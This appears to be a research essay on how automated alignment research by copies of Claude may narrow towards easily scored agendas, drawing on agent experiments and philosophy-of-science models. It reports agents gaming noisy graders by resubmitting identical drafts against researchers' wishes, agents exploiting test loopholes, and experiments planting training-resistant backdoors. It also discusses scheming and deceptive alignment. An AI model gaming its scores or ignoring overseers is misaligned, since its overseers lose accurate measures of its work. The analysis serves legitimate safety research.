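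The experiment shows that the effect of different starting points fades quickly when agents share a leaderboard and are free to abandon the approaches they were assigned. It did not test lasting variety, so it remains open whether a team whose agents kept using different approaches would have done better on jailbreaks.

### Forcing agents to be different

A laboratory can reject proposals that are too predictable instead of varying where agents start. Chen and colleagues tried this on sycophancy and power seeking. A Claude Sonnet 5 judge searched the web for earlier work and rated from 1 to 100 how surprising each proposal would be to someone who knew the field. Only proposals rated above 60 went on to training, and agents could resubmit without limit.

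The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while the human ideas for those failures scored 36 and 41. On the benchmarks, the filtered search beat the ordinary one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking. Petri, a separate audit in which one model improvises conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another, gave different results. There the novel method was far safer on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary method and barely better than no training.

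Each failure had one filtered run, so it is hard to conclude more than that novelty can both help and mislead. A laboratory that looked only at the benchmarks would have picked the wrong run as the filter's success.

Filtering for novelty also did not ensure variety. The judge compared each proposal only with published work, so five agents could have passed the filter with the same surprising idea. To protect variety, a filter would have to penalise proposals that resemble the team's own recent attempts.

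During development, Wen and colleagues considered an evolutionary search, which picks ideas to modify according to their scores and can give extra weight to neglected directions. It keeps a team spread out very effectively, but it uses only the final score. If a run fails because of a bad setting, the algorithm may drop the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the training logs can fix the setting and try again. Wen and colleagues preferred to let the agents choose what to work on. An agent that understands why an attempt at an unpopular approach failed can fix it, but no rule stops an agent from leaving that approach for something it would rather work on.

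### Why the two studies disagree about directions

April's directions kept the agents apart and came with a higher score. August's five ideas did neither. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can yet say which difference is responsible:

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on a team | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision, on which most known methods scored around 0.2 | Widely studied failures; jailbreaks for the test of five ideas |
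| Shared literature survey | None described | Yes, with step-by-step recipes |
| What each agent received | A vague direction | A complete written method |
| Teams compared | One of each kind | Seven of each kind on jailbreaks; 30 runs against 30 across seven failures |

Everything that follows is inference, because neither study changed these features one at a time.

The simplest explanation for the difference in scores is chance, given the number of runs. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same condition on sycophancy, results varied by more than the gaps between most of the setups they were comparing. If the April task is similarly noisy, one team could beat another by a wide margin through luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the difference in variety, because unguided agents crowded onto similar methods in both studies.

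Vagueness may explain why April's directions lasted. An agent told to use interpretability tools can abandon a dozen failed methods and still be following its instruction. An agent given a complete method has much less room to change course, and once the method stalls, it can see on the leaderboard what to copy. April's development logs offer some support for this explanation. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse than with vague directions. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work, and the pool leaned heavily towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced this imbalance but did not remove it. Specific ideas disappointed in both studies, although April's observations were informal and its ideas came from Claude, whereas August's came from people.

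How well published methods already work could matter as well. They did badly on weak-to-strong supervision, so having every agent start with the obvious approach could hurt results a lot. For sycophancy or jailbreaks, every agent got a method from the survey that already worked to some degree. Variety probably helps more where the standard method is poor. If so, the August result should carry over to well-studied problems and the April result to open ones, which would include most of the problems the smaller alignment agendas work on.

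The newer model might also need less guidance, but this possibility has the least support. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 converged on single families of methods at least as readily as the April results would suggest, so if the model needed no directions, that was not because it explored more widely on its own.

To separate these explanations, someone could run April's task again with Claude Opus 4.8, giving vague directions to five teams and none to another five. This would be fairly cheap, at about $180,000 in April's prices. Giving the shared survey to half of the teams in each group would show whether the survey cancels the benefit.

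### Reruns at Arcadia Impact

The agents in both Anthropic studies could see each other's work, so some of the convergence may be imitation. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gave separate teams of four to six Claude agents a task and a leaderboard, let them work for about 16 hours, and then reran some tasks from scratch.

In one task, the agents had to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, so firmly that later training would not remove it. The test was too easy, and the agents reached the maximum score at once. They then invented harder tests and used them to develop a method that worked. A second team, with one agent fewer, also concluded that the score was useless, built its own stronger attacks and tried strategies equivalent to the first team's.

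Another task went badly twice in the same way. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have absorbed their opinions from Claude, and language models graded the drafts. The first team noticed that identical drafts received different grades, so it began resubmitting the same text, hoping to get a higher grade by chance. The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the weights in the scoring and offered them a human draft to build on. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting.

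For the rerun, the researchers changed the number of agents, extended the run from six to 16 hours, did not intervene, and replaced Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8. The second team also resubmitted identical drafts. Both teams found the same unusual piece of evidence. They counted how much of the code Claude had written in Inspect, a widely used framework for testing models.

The two teams in each pair never communicated, so imitation cannot explain why they matched. The cause could be the shared task, scoring and tools, or habits common to Claude models. One rerun per task is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the researchers judged the similarity by reading logs rather than using a measure such as entropy. They also warn that people who read such logs tend to find what they expect. Still, the reruns give reason to doubt that a second team of copies provides an independent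 check. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents with the same weights, training and data will tend to have correlated errors. Rerunning the tasks with another developer's model would be a stronger test than switching from one Claude model to another.

### From methods to agendas

Each of these results concerns methods within a single problem, nearly always a scored one. The researchers chose such problems because a machine can grade them, and that choice fixed the agenda before any agent started. In the example above, the nine agents in nine method families have an entropy of 3.17 bits over methods but 0 over agendas, because all nine are doing scalable oversight.

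Convergence on methods does not imply convergence on agendas. Within a problem, a shared leaderboard shows which method is ahead, and it is often sensible for agents to switch to it, as the August agents did when the scores favored it. No common score compares a circuit description with an impossibility theorem, so agents choosing between agendas would not face that pressure. They might spread out more as a result, or they might default to whatever their training and the literature mention most, with no result that could pull them away from it.

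An experiment on agendas would therefore have to start from a goal that several of them are meant to serve, such as making it less likely that a future model deceives its developers. Each team of copies would receive a fixed budget of model usage and computing and decide how to divide it. The teams would not be given a single score to raise. The researchers would record both what the copies proposed and where the budget went, since a team can list ten agendas and use its whole budget on one.

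People who did not know which team had written a project would then assign it to an agenda based on its assumptions about safety and its criteria for progress. Sorting by technique would only measure variety of methods again, as the existing studies did. With four agendas, the maximum entropy would be 2 bits.

A test of convergence would compare whole teams, with at least as many of each kind as the seven Chen and colleagues used. Some teams would choose freely, and in others each agent would receive a vaguely described agenda. Teams built on another developer's model would show whether a preference is specific to one model or shared across models. Human teams with the same brief would provide the baseline that both Anthropic studies lack. The literature survey would also have to vary, because a survey full of benchmark papers could by itself produce a preference for benchmark work.

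To tell crowding out from justified reallocation, the researchers could give some teams a sound negative result about an agenda's central method. For other teams, they would only move that agenda's papers from the front of the survey to the back. A team that allocates effort for good reasons should respond to the negative result and ignore the order of the papers. If an agenda loses a large part of its budget only because its papers were moved, it is being crowded out.

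Judging the output would probably cost more than producing it. Twenty teams of five agents, each working for 48 hours, would use about $19,000 of model time at the August rate of $4 an hour, before the cost of experiments. If each team returned 20 projects and four specialists each spent ten minutes on every project, the reviews would take about 267 hours and cost $40,000 at $150 an hour. Ten minutes is also very little time to judge a new definition of agency. The experiment could show within weeks where copies of a model put their effort, but for the theoretical agendas it might take years to learn whether that effort was well spent.

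## Why agendas with scores attract automated effort

An agenda can lose its share of automated research even if the model doing the work has no preference at all. The drift argument, which explains how, has three premises:

1. Automated researchers make progress fastest on work that a machine can score.
2. Agendas differ in how much of their work a machine can score.
3. Visible progress attracts compute, money and human attention.

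If all three hold, effort moves towards the agendas with good scores without anyone deciding that it should. In a hypothetical example, two equally promising agendas each start with half of a laboratory's compute. The same compute yields three reportable results in agenda A for every one in agenda B, and each quarter the laboratory divides its compute in proportion to the previous quarter's results. The ratio of A's share to B's triples each quarter, so A gets 75% in the second quarter, 90% in the third and 96% in the fourth. Diminishing returns would reduce the imbalance, but it could remain large. If results grew only with the square root of compute, A's share would still level off at 90%.

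Real laboratories presumably use less crude rules. The drift would also be a justified reallocation of effort if the agendas that are easy to score were the most promising. Showing crowding out therefore requires a fourth premise, that ease of scoring is a poor guide to how promising an agenda is.

### What a machine can score

A task is outcome-gradable if a machine can score its success. Weak-to-strong supervision is an example, because a server can calculate the performance gap recovered. Wen and colleagues point out that most of today's alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

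Fuzzy tasks, such as choosing among the TASTE proposals, lack clear criteria, and people judge them unreliably. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about whether a future agent will scheme (covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective). The paper's full term is "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", because some tasks without clear criteria are easy to judge. For example, people can agree that a photograph shows a bus even if they can't write down how they know.

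Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a body of research, and dividing resources among its directions, as a fuzzy task. So the people who would have to notice and correct the drift are doing work at which human judgement is unreliable, and a rising score is tempting to rely on.

Most agendas contain both kinds of task. Wen and colleagues picked a scalable oversight problem because it was outcome-gradable, yet Chen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Both descriptions are fair. A small replica with known answers produces a score, but nobody can score how closely the replica resembles people overseeing a system smarter than themselves. The other agendas divide in a similar way:

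| Agenda | What a machine can score | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training against measured failures | Benchmark results | Whether the benchmarks cover the failures that matter |
| Scalable oversight | Performance in replicas with known answers | Whether the replicas resemble the real problem |
| Interpretability | A probe's accuracy; the effect of altering a proposed circuit | Whether the description leaves out anything important |
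| Agent foundations | Whether a proof is valid | Whether the definitions capture the right concepts |

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they can test ideas with experiments or formal methods, so this category includes mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Most of what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research is normal science, while attempts to formalise agency are conceptual.

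On this definition, research is conceptual when there is no way to test it, regardless of how much original thinking it took. Relativity took a great deal of original thinking, but physicists could check its predictions, so it falls under normal science. Research can move between categories. Deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to protect other goals, began as a theoretical discussion, but researchers ran experiments on it once models were capable enough.

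The second premise therefore holds, but people can build scores for agendas that lack them. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, which automated researchers could then use.

### Whether a score speeds agents up

Automated researchers can clearly make fast progress when they have a score. Besides running experiments on small models, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten alignment failures at once in an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but not invent training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.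 This comparison probably overstates Sonnet's success, because Sonnet was optimising for that audit.

Part of the first premise is that agents are slower without a score. Neither Anthropic study tested this, because neither included an unscored condition. Chen and colleagues say, however, that agents have no score to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The near-chance results on the TASTE benchmark suggest that an agent could not easily replace the missing score with its own judgement of which idea is better.

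There is some evidence on the other side. When the backdoor test in Arcadia Impact's experiment was too easy, the agents built harder tests and used them to make progress. Carlsmith says conceptual research could even be easier to automate than empirical research, since nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish. He already considered the models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

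An agent could probably write 20 essays on the nature of agency in an afternoon, and one of them might contain a real advance, but specialists might need months to work out which one. The premise is most likely to hold if "progress" means progress that other people can recognise quickly, which is also the kind that would influence a budget.

Some problems also take longer to score than others. The August agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt was short. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and measuring them reliably could take many such runs. Chen and colleagues raise the concern that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Even among problems with scores, effort could therefore drift towards those that are quickest to score.

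### Whether resources follow visible progress

Little direct evidence exists on how alignment budgets respond to results. In the two Anthropic studies, however, scores influenced the choice of problem before there was any progress to reward. Chen and colleagues wanted benchmarks so that they could measure success, and because they consider automation safer with a benchmark than with open-ended human judgement. These are good reasons in a first test of automated researchers, since finding out whether the agents work requires a way to tell success from failure, but they will apply to later studies too.

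Other sciences offer an analogy. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, and measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered. The area was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and it was smaller in more than 70% of subfields. Yet papers that used AI received almost twice as many citations a year, and junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

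Hao and colleagues also examined why AI use was concentrated in certain topics. A topic's funding priority and the original impact of its research had almost nothing to do with it, but the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal. Data determines where AI works well, much as a score does in automated alignment research.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar concentration in a wider set of 227 million works from 46 fields. Research that used AI as a method covered fewer topics and received more citations, and they call the extra citations unwarranted. It was also retracted more often, although not in computer science, the field closest to alignment. Both studies rely mainly on the same database, OpenAlex, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

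The analogy supports only a weak version of the third premise, because the narrowing is small, the data are correlational, and nearly all of these papers come from people using AI as a tool. The finding about funding priority also suggests that funders did not cause the concentration. Scientists may have moved to data-rich topics on their own initiative, encouraged by citations and promotions. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent would be researchers choosing to supervise the agents that produce publishable results.

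### Whether what is easy to score is also what matters

Wei Dai's 2025 post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that researchers and funders tend to overlook the safety problems that are obscure to company leaders and policymakers. Dai also claims that solving the easily understood problems can do harm, because it removes the visible reasons to delay releasing a dangerous system while the obscure problems remain.

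One commenter replied that the problems people understand may well be the important ones, and that many neglected problems are probably neglected for good reason. They also doubted that visible problems delay anything. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

An agenda can be easy to understand without being easy to score. Anyone can grasp the danger of losing control of an AI system, but no benchmark measures it directly. Still, a similar disagreement arises over scores. Having a score raises an agenda's promise to some extent, because extra compute can then produce improvements that people can check. But a score doesn't show whether the agenda addresses the most dangerous failures, or how many people are already working on it. The fourth premise seems right if it means that scores are an incomplete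 guide to promise, though a laboratory that ignored them would waste a lot of compute.

### Claims that are unsafe to verify by trial

In most fields, people eventually find out when a score is misleading. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute argues in *Automating Alignment May Be Harder Than Automating Capabilities* (2026) that this may not happen in alignment. Griffin starts from a trade-off between how directly a test measures what people care about and how safe the test is. For example, giving a new drug to a patient is a direct test but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what the drug does in a body.

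A company that wants an AI to make money can move along this trade-off gradually. It can train the AI to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, then the company itself. Each step measures the company's goal more directly and puts more at risk, but the company can usually learn from even a costly failure and try again. The equivalent final step in alignment is to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it turns against people. If it does, there may be no second attempt. Rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators is safer, but it may only teach agents to be convincing.

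This asymmetry removes a force that would otherwise reverse the drift, though it does not cause the drift. A trading firm that put all its effort into the wrong metric would lose money and change course, but a laboratory that trained its models against the wrong benchmarks might see only good results until it deployed a system capable of serious harm.

A benchmark can show that a training method reduces deception in today's models, but testing whether the method will still work on a far more capable system is as unsafe as testing any theorist's claim about superintelligence. Someone comparing an agenda that has scores with one that doesn't could easily credit the first with more evidence than it has.

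Griffin identifies two disagreements behind the argument, one over how much today's experiments teach about superhuman systems and the other over how abruptly models will change. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, laboratories can check their methods on every new model while mistakes are still survivable, and scores remain useful for longer. Gradual change would not help with a failure that appears only once a system is powerful enough to get away with it.

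### Handing scored work to agents

Wen and colleagues see automation as a way to help the neglected agendas. They think agents should take over well-specified problems so that researchers can spend more time on the vaguer, riskier projects that most need human judgement. The portfolio as a whole could then become more balanced even if automated effort were heavily concentrated on scored work, because researchers would shift to the neglected agendas.

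The April study offers evidence both for and against this. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising their own would have. However, they also worked hard to make their tests difficult to cheat, and still failed to predict the agents' tricks. On the coding task, for instance, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, and worked out which AI model had written each one and whether that model's programs tended to be correct. Chen and colleagues add that people have to keep revising benchmarks as models improve and old tests become too easy. Researchers might therefore spend the time they save on building new scores.

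If Wen and colleagues are right, staff records should show people spending more hours on unscored problems after automation than before. A larger share of their remaining research time would not be enough if most of their week went to maintaining benchmarks. Neither Anthropic study reports such figures. The freed researchers would also need the right skills, since someone who has spent years training models may not be much help with a theory of agency.

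### Using empirical work to automate conceptual work

In his more ambitious reply, Carlsmith accepts that empirical research is easier to automate and proposes automating it first. Laboratories could then use large amounts of automated empirical research to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. On this view, the early concentration on work that experiments can check is a planned first stage.

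The plan depends on experiments in which the researchers know the answer but the evaluators do not. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who missed them at first find them with AI assistance. They could also train a model only on data up to a certain date and check its forecasts of later events. An evaluation method that passed many such tests would deserve some trust on questions without known answers.

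Bowkis and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests teaches it about those tests. If they measure honesty badly, the training will not make the model good at designing better ones. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones more reliably. For example, someone would still have to decide how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about that too.

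Carlsmith's view would gain support if evaluation methods kept working as researchers moved from physics to philosophy and then to alignment proposals. Closer agreement with experts on a test such as TASTE would be encouraging but not sufficient, because the experts may be wrong. For a stronger test, researchers could record an evaluation method's verdicts on today's theoretical claims, wait until experiments can check some of those claims, and count how often the verdicts were correct.

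The laboratory would also have to move resources to conceptual research once the evaluation methods worked. Carlsmith does not argue for a particular balance between the two, and harder work planned for later is easy to postpone. If the evaluation methods improved for several years while conceptual research received no more compute or staff time, the laboratory would seem to have drifted into its early focus on evaluation.

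### Theory and machine-checked proofs

Agent foundations is the hardest case, because its central questions are conceptual and few specialists work on them. But part of its work can now be scored very well, because a computer can check every step of an argument written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. An agent can submit a proof, see where it fails, repair it and try again, much as the August agents did with their leaderboard.

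AI systems have already produced major results that passed this kind of check. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can, in rare cases, predict that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points, which is impossible in nature. The company certified the proof in Lean. According to Scientific American, this all but guarantees that the proof is correct.

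Mathematicians had agreed on the Navier–Stokes equations, and on the question to answer about them, long before the model started. Much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right question. Suppose a theorist defines a safe agent as one that never resists being switched off, and an AI system proves that a design meets this definition. Lean would accept a correct proof even if the agent could trick its operators into never wanting to switch it off, because the definition left out part of what the theorist meant by safety.

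A proof checker cannot measure a result's importance. In 2016 the quantum information theorist Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI later produced a proof that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct and loved the problem, but did not consider it anywhere near the most important in the field.

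Proof checkers could help agent foundations keep its share of compute while changing the work done within the agenda. Agents would find it easiest to prove theorems about existing definitions, and those theorems would count as visible progress. The search for better definitions could shrink even as the agenda received more compute.

Proofs that are easy to produce could also help theorists refine their definitions. A theorist could ask agents to derive hundreds of consequences from a proposed definition of agency and look for absurd ones. If the definition implied that a thermostat plans for the future, the theorist would have a good reason to revise it. Checking a definition this way doesn't require a dangerous trial, but a person still has to recognise the absurdity, and a definition without absurd consequences may still be irrelevant to real systems.

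Carlsmith is sceptical about theory that neither experiments nor formal methods can check. Carlsmith notes that engineers need a deep understanding of rockets and nuclear reactors, and that much of it came from testable research. Theoretical progress that makes no empirical predictions may therefore be less useful. A theorist could answer that the relevant predictions are about systems that do not exist yet and that nobody could safely test.

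A laboratory could at least watch for the change within the agenda by counting how many of its agents' results in agent foundations prove something about an existing definition, and how many propose a new definition that other theorists later use.

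## The case for spreading effort, and when it fails

Preventing crowding out is worthwhile only if a laboratory benefits from keeping several agendas alive. If one agenda is far more likely than the rest to make advanced AI safe, perhaps every agent should work on it. Since 1990, philosophers of science have used small mathematical models to study when a research community should concentrate on its best idea and when it should divide its effort among several. The models leave out most of what happens in real research, but they show which facts the answer depends on.

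### Why the likeliest theory should not get everyone

Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) starts with a fable in which chemists in 1787 are choosing between the old phlogiston theory and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours the old theory by 51 to 49 until Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the odds. As the news spreads, every rational chemist changes sides. Nobody has misjudged the evidence, yet Kitcher calls this community badly run because, with the odds so close, some chemists should have been working on each theory all along.

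Copies of one model that read the same evidence could behave much like these chemists. Human scientists are usually less uniform. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to rule out continental drift, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, which turned out to be largely right.

A community can spread its effort across theories without anyone believing the weaker one. A chemist can think the phlogiston theory is probably wrong and still work on it, because enough other people are working on its rival. Kitcher points out that this makes sense only if the chemist wants the community to find the answer, and doesn't care only about holding true beliefs.

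Kitcher works out how many people should pursue each method by giving every method a return function, which is the chance that it delivers the answer when n people work on it. This chance is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with each extra person, and levels off at the method's chance of success with unlimited effort. The community should choose the split of people that gives the highest total chance of getting the answer.

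Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. That is often false in alignment, so a calculation like this gives at most the chance of producing a solution, which the laboratory would still have to recognise.

### An example with two agendas

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of effort to divide between two agendas, and at most one of them can succeed. With x units of effort, their chances of success are:

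Agenda A: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−x/30))

Agenda B: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−x/30))

With unlimited effort, A would have a 60% chance of working and B a 30% chance. In the remaining 10% of cases, neither can work. The number 30 sets how quickly returns diminish. The first 30 units of effort achieve 63% of an agenda's potential, and the next 30 add only another 23%.

If A gets everything, the chance of success is 0.58. But the hundredth unit spent on A adds only 0.07 percentage points, while the first unit spent on B would add almost a full point. The laboratory should therefore move effort to B until one more unit would add the same amount in either place. Writing s for the scale, here 30, Kitcher's formula puts that point where A has

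x = 50 + (s/2) × ln 2

units, or about 60. The best split is therefore roughly 60 to 40. It gives A a 0.52 chance and B a 0.22 chance, for a total of 0.74.

The laboratory does not need to find the exact split. Dividing the effort equally gives a chance of 0.73. Moving only ten units from A to B raises the chance from 0.58 to 0.66, which is nearly half of the possible gain.

The scale matters much more:

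| Scale s | Best split (A to B) | Chance with the best split | Chance with everything on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 to 40 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 71 to 29 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 85 to 15 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 100 to 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Once s exceeds about 144, the hundredth unit on A is still worth more than the first unit on B, so the laboratory should back A alone. The advantage of splitting is already nearly gone at s = 100, where it is only 0.6 percentage points. Agenda B has the same 30% ceiling in every row, so the case for funding it can disappear even though nobody has learned anything bad about it.

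The example also shows that an agenda's promise differs from its chance of being right. B is half as likely as A to be right, but once A is about 21 units ahead, the next unit would do as much good on B as on A.

Real alignment agendas may not be mutually exclusive. If A and B succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, the best split becomes about 69 to 31, and the gain over backing A alone falls from 16 percentage points to five. If safety requires both to succeed, backing A alone has no chance of achieving it. Correlated errors, which the next section examines, would make splitting effort less valuable because both agendas could fail for the same reason.

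### Returns on many copies of one model

The case for spreading automated effort therefore depends on how fast returns diminish when a laboratory adds copies of a model to one agenda. Anthropic's experiments offer some hints about this, although they were not designed to measure it.

In the August study, scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run. If an agenda's chance of success levelled off as quickly, s would be about 16 in the example above, and splitting would be clearly best. However, those scores measured progress on one benchmarked problem. An agenda contains many problems, and agents that have exhausted one can start on the next, so returns could diminish slowly across the agenda even if they diminish quickly on each problem.

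The copies tend to converge on similar methods, which should make returns within an agenda diminish faster, since a tenth agent that repeats the work of the other nine adds little. Using more varied methods within the agenda could help. Vague research directions, which kept the April agents from converging, might make the tenth agent useful again and so weaken the case for moving it to another agenda. But varied methods offer no protection if the agenda's basic assumptions are wrong.

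Once an agenda produces more results than its specialists can check, adding more AI agents to it achieves almost nothing. Moving those agents to another agenda helps only if the specialists there have time to check their work. A laboratory deciding how to divide its effort should probably measure that effort in whichever resource runs out first, which may well be expert attention.

Returns may also start slowly, as in Kitcher's second type of return function, which speeds up once a critical mass of people has assembled and then flattens. With the same ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, if each agenda needs 40 units to reach its full potential, the laboratory can fully support both, for a total chance of 0.9. If each needs all 100 units, backing A alone gives 0.6, and a 60–40 split lowers the chance to 0.49. The first ten units on B would add less than one percentage point, compared with 8.5 points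 in the earlier example. A small allocation to a neglected agenda could therefore add a lot or almost nothing, depending on whether the work needs a critical mass.

A laboratory could measure how much adding copies of the model helps on a single problem. It could give the problem to teams of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies, run several teams of each size, and count how often they find a method that also works on fresh data. A whole agenda can't be tested this way because it succeeds or fails only once, so specialists would have to estimate what doubling its resources would achieve.

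### How rewards divide human scientists

In human science, nobody assigns every researcher to a theory. Kitcher argues that ambition can help spread researchers across theories. Suppose a prize goes to one person chosen at random from everyone who used the successful method. In the example with a scale of 30, let 100 researchers each supply one unit of effort. If they all work on A, each has a 0.58% chance of the prize, but the first to switch to B would have a 0.98% chance. Researchers keep switching until 78 work on A and 22 on B, at which point nobody gains by moving. The community's chance of success is then 0.71, close to the best possible 0.74, although nobody was trying to improve it.

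Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses the same reasoning to explain the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens treats any reward scheme as a way to allocate effort among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule works especially well when a second success adds little benefit to society. That condition fits the race to find a molecule's structure better than it fits alignment, where a second, independent demonstration that a system is safe could be very valuable. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the argument assumes published findings replicate, while the priority rule discourages people from checking whether they do.

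Rewards can also lead researchers to crowd into one field or method. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models researchers who choose one of two fields to advance their careers and cannot change later. News about a field arrives faster when more people work in it. In the version where the news is bad news, everyone ends up in the same field. Kitcher found a related problem with methods that need a critical mass of researchers. One person who leaves the popular method for such a method achieves nothing alone, so nobody leaves. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

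The incentives that spread human scientists across research agendas will not spread automated researchers, because automated researchers have no careers and an agent that hill-climbs on a shared leaderboard gains nothing by choosing an uncrowded agenda. But a laboratory can assign its agents to different agendas. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who has complete control over the scientific workforce and always judges the merits of theories correctly. Real laboratories have something like that control over their agents, but their judgment is fallible.

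### Temporary disagreement

In Kitcher's models, everyone knows each approach's odds of success. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in papers from 2007 and 2010, studied communities that have to learn those odds from experience, and found that such a community can abandon the better approach too early.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug is known to work half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, gives the drug they prefer to 1,000 patients, and updates their opinion on their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. If bad luck turns everyone against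 it, the evidence stops and nobody discovers the mistake.

Zollman compared small groups in which all the doctors shared results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor heard from only two neighbours. The fully connected groups reached agreement faster but chose the worse drug more often. In a ring, misleading results spread slowly, so a few doctors keep prescribing the new drug long enough to correct the others. Philosophers call this temporary disagreement transient diversity. Zollman also produced it by giving the doctors stronger initial opinions.

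Some philosophers took the result as a reason for scientists to communicate less. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that the ring has an advantage only in a narrow range. With six doctors, the advantage shrinks to about two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and disappears at 53%. It also shrinks when the doctors treat more patients per round or when the group is larger. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better drug in every run and the fully connected group found it in 99.12% of runs. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

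This criticism applies to restricting communication. Rosenstock and colleagues still consider the benefit of transient diversity robust, although easy problems require less of it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many known ways of improving group decisions, from individual inertia to noisy communication, work by maintaining a variety of solutions until the group agrees.

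Alignment agendas look like a hard case for learning, because there is little evidence about which will work on future systems. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that a real community can seldom tell where it falls in such a model's range, and that the model only loosely matches the world anyway. Their practical advice is easier to apply, and it is to collect more data or get members to test options they do not currently favour. A laboratory could follow it by letting its agents read one another's results while requiring some of them to stay on an agenda that is behind. It could do this with a reserved share, a minimum fraction of resources that an agenda keeps whatever its current score. Without such a rule, the agents' variety could disappear as quickly as it did in the August test on jailbreaks.

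### Searching an unknown landscape

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) also drops the assumption that scientists know the odds. It represents a research topic as a landscape on a 101-by-101 grid. Each square is an approach, meaning a combination of a question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories, and the square's height is the significance of what a scientist would find there. The landscape has two hills on a flat plain, and scientists can see only their immediate surroundings.

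Weisberg and Muldoon simulated three kinds of scientist. Controls move uphill and ignore everyone else, followers prefer squares that others have visited, and mavericks prefer unvisited ones. Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of simulations, after 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of simulations but took 6,075 rounds on average, and 200 followers found both in only 12%. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant squares explored from 17% to 28%. Because being a maverick presumably takes more resources, Weisberg and Muldoon recommended a large group of followers with a few mavericks to stimulate them.

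Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the program. A "greater than or equal to" sign that should have been "greater than" left most followers stepping back and forth between two squares. The controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a slope, then climbed it, found both summits in 249 rounds on average. In a corrected simulation, the mavericks were still good searchers, but they no longer helped the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the significant squares alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them.

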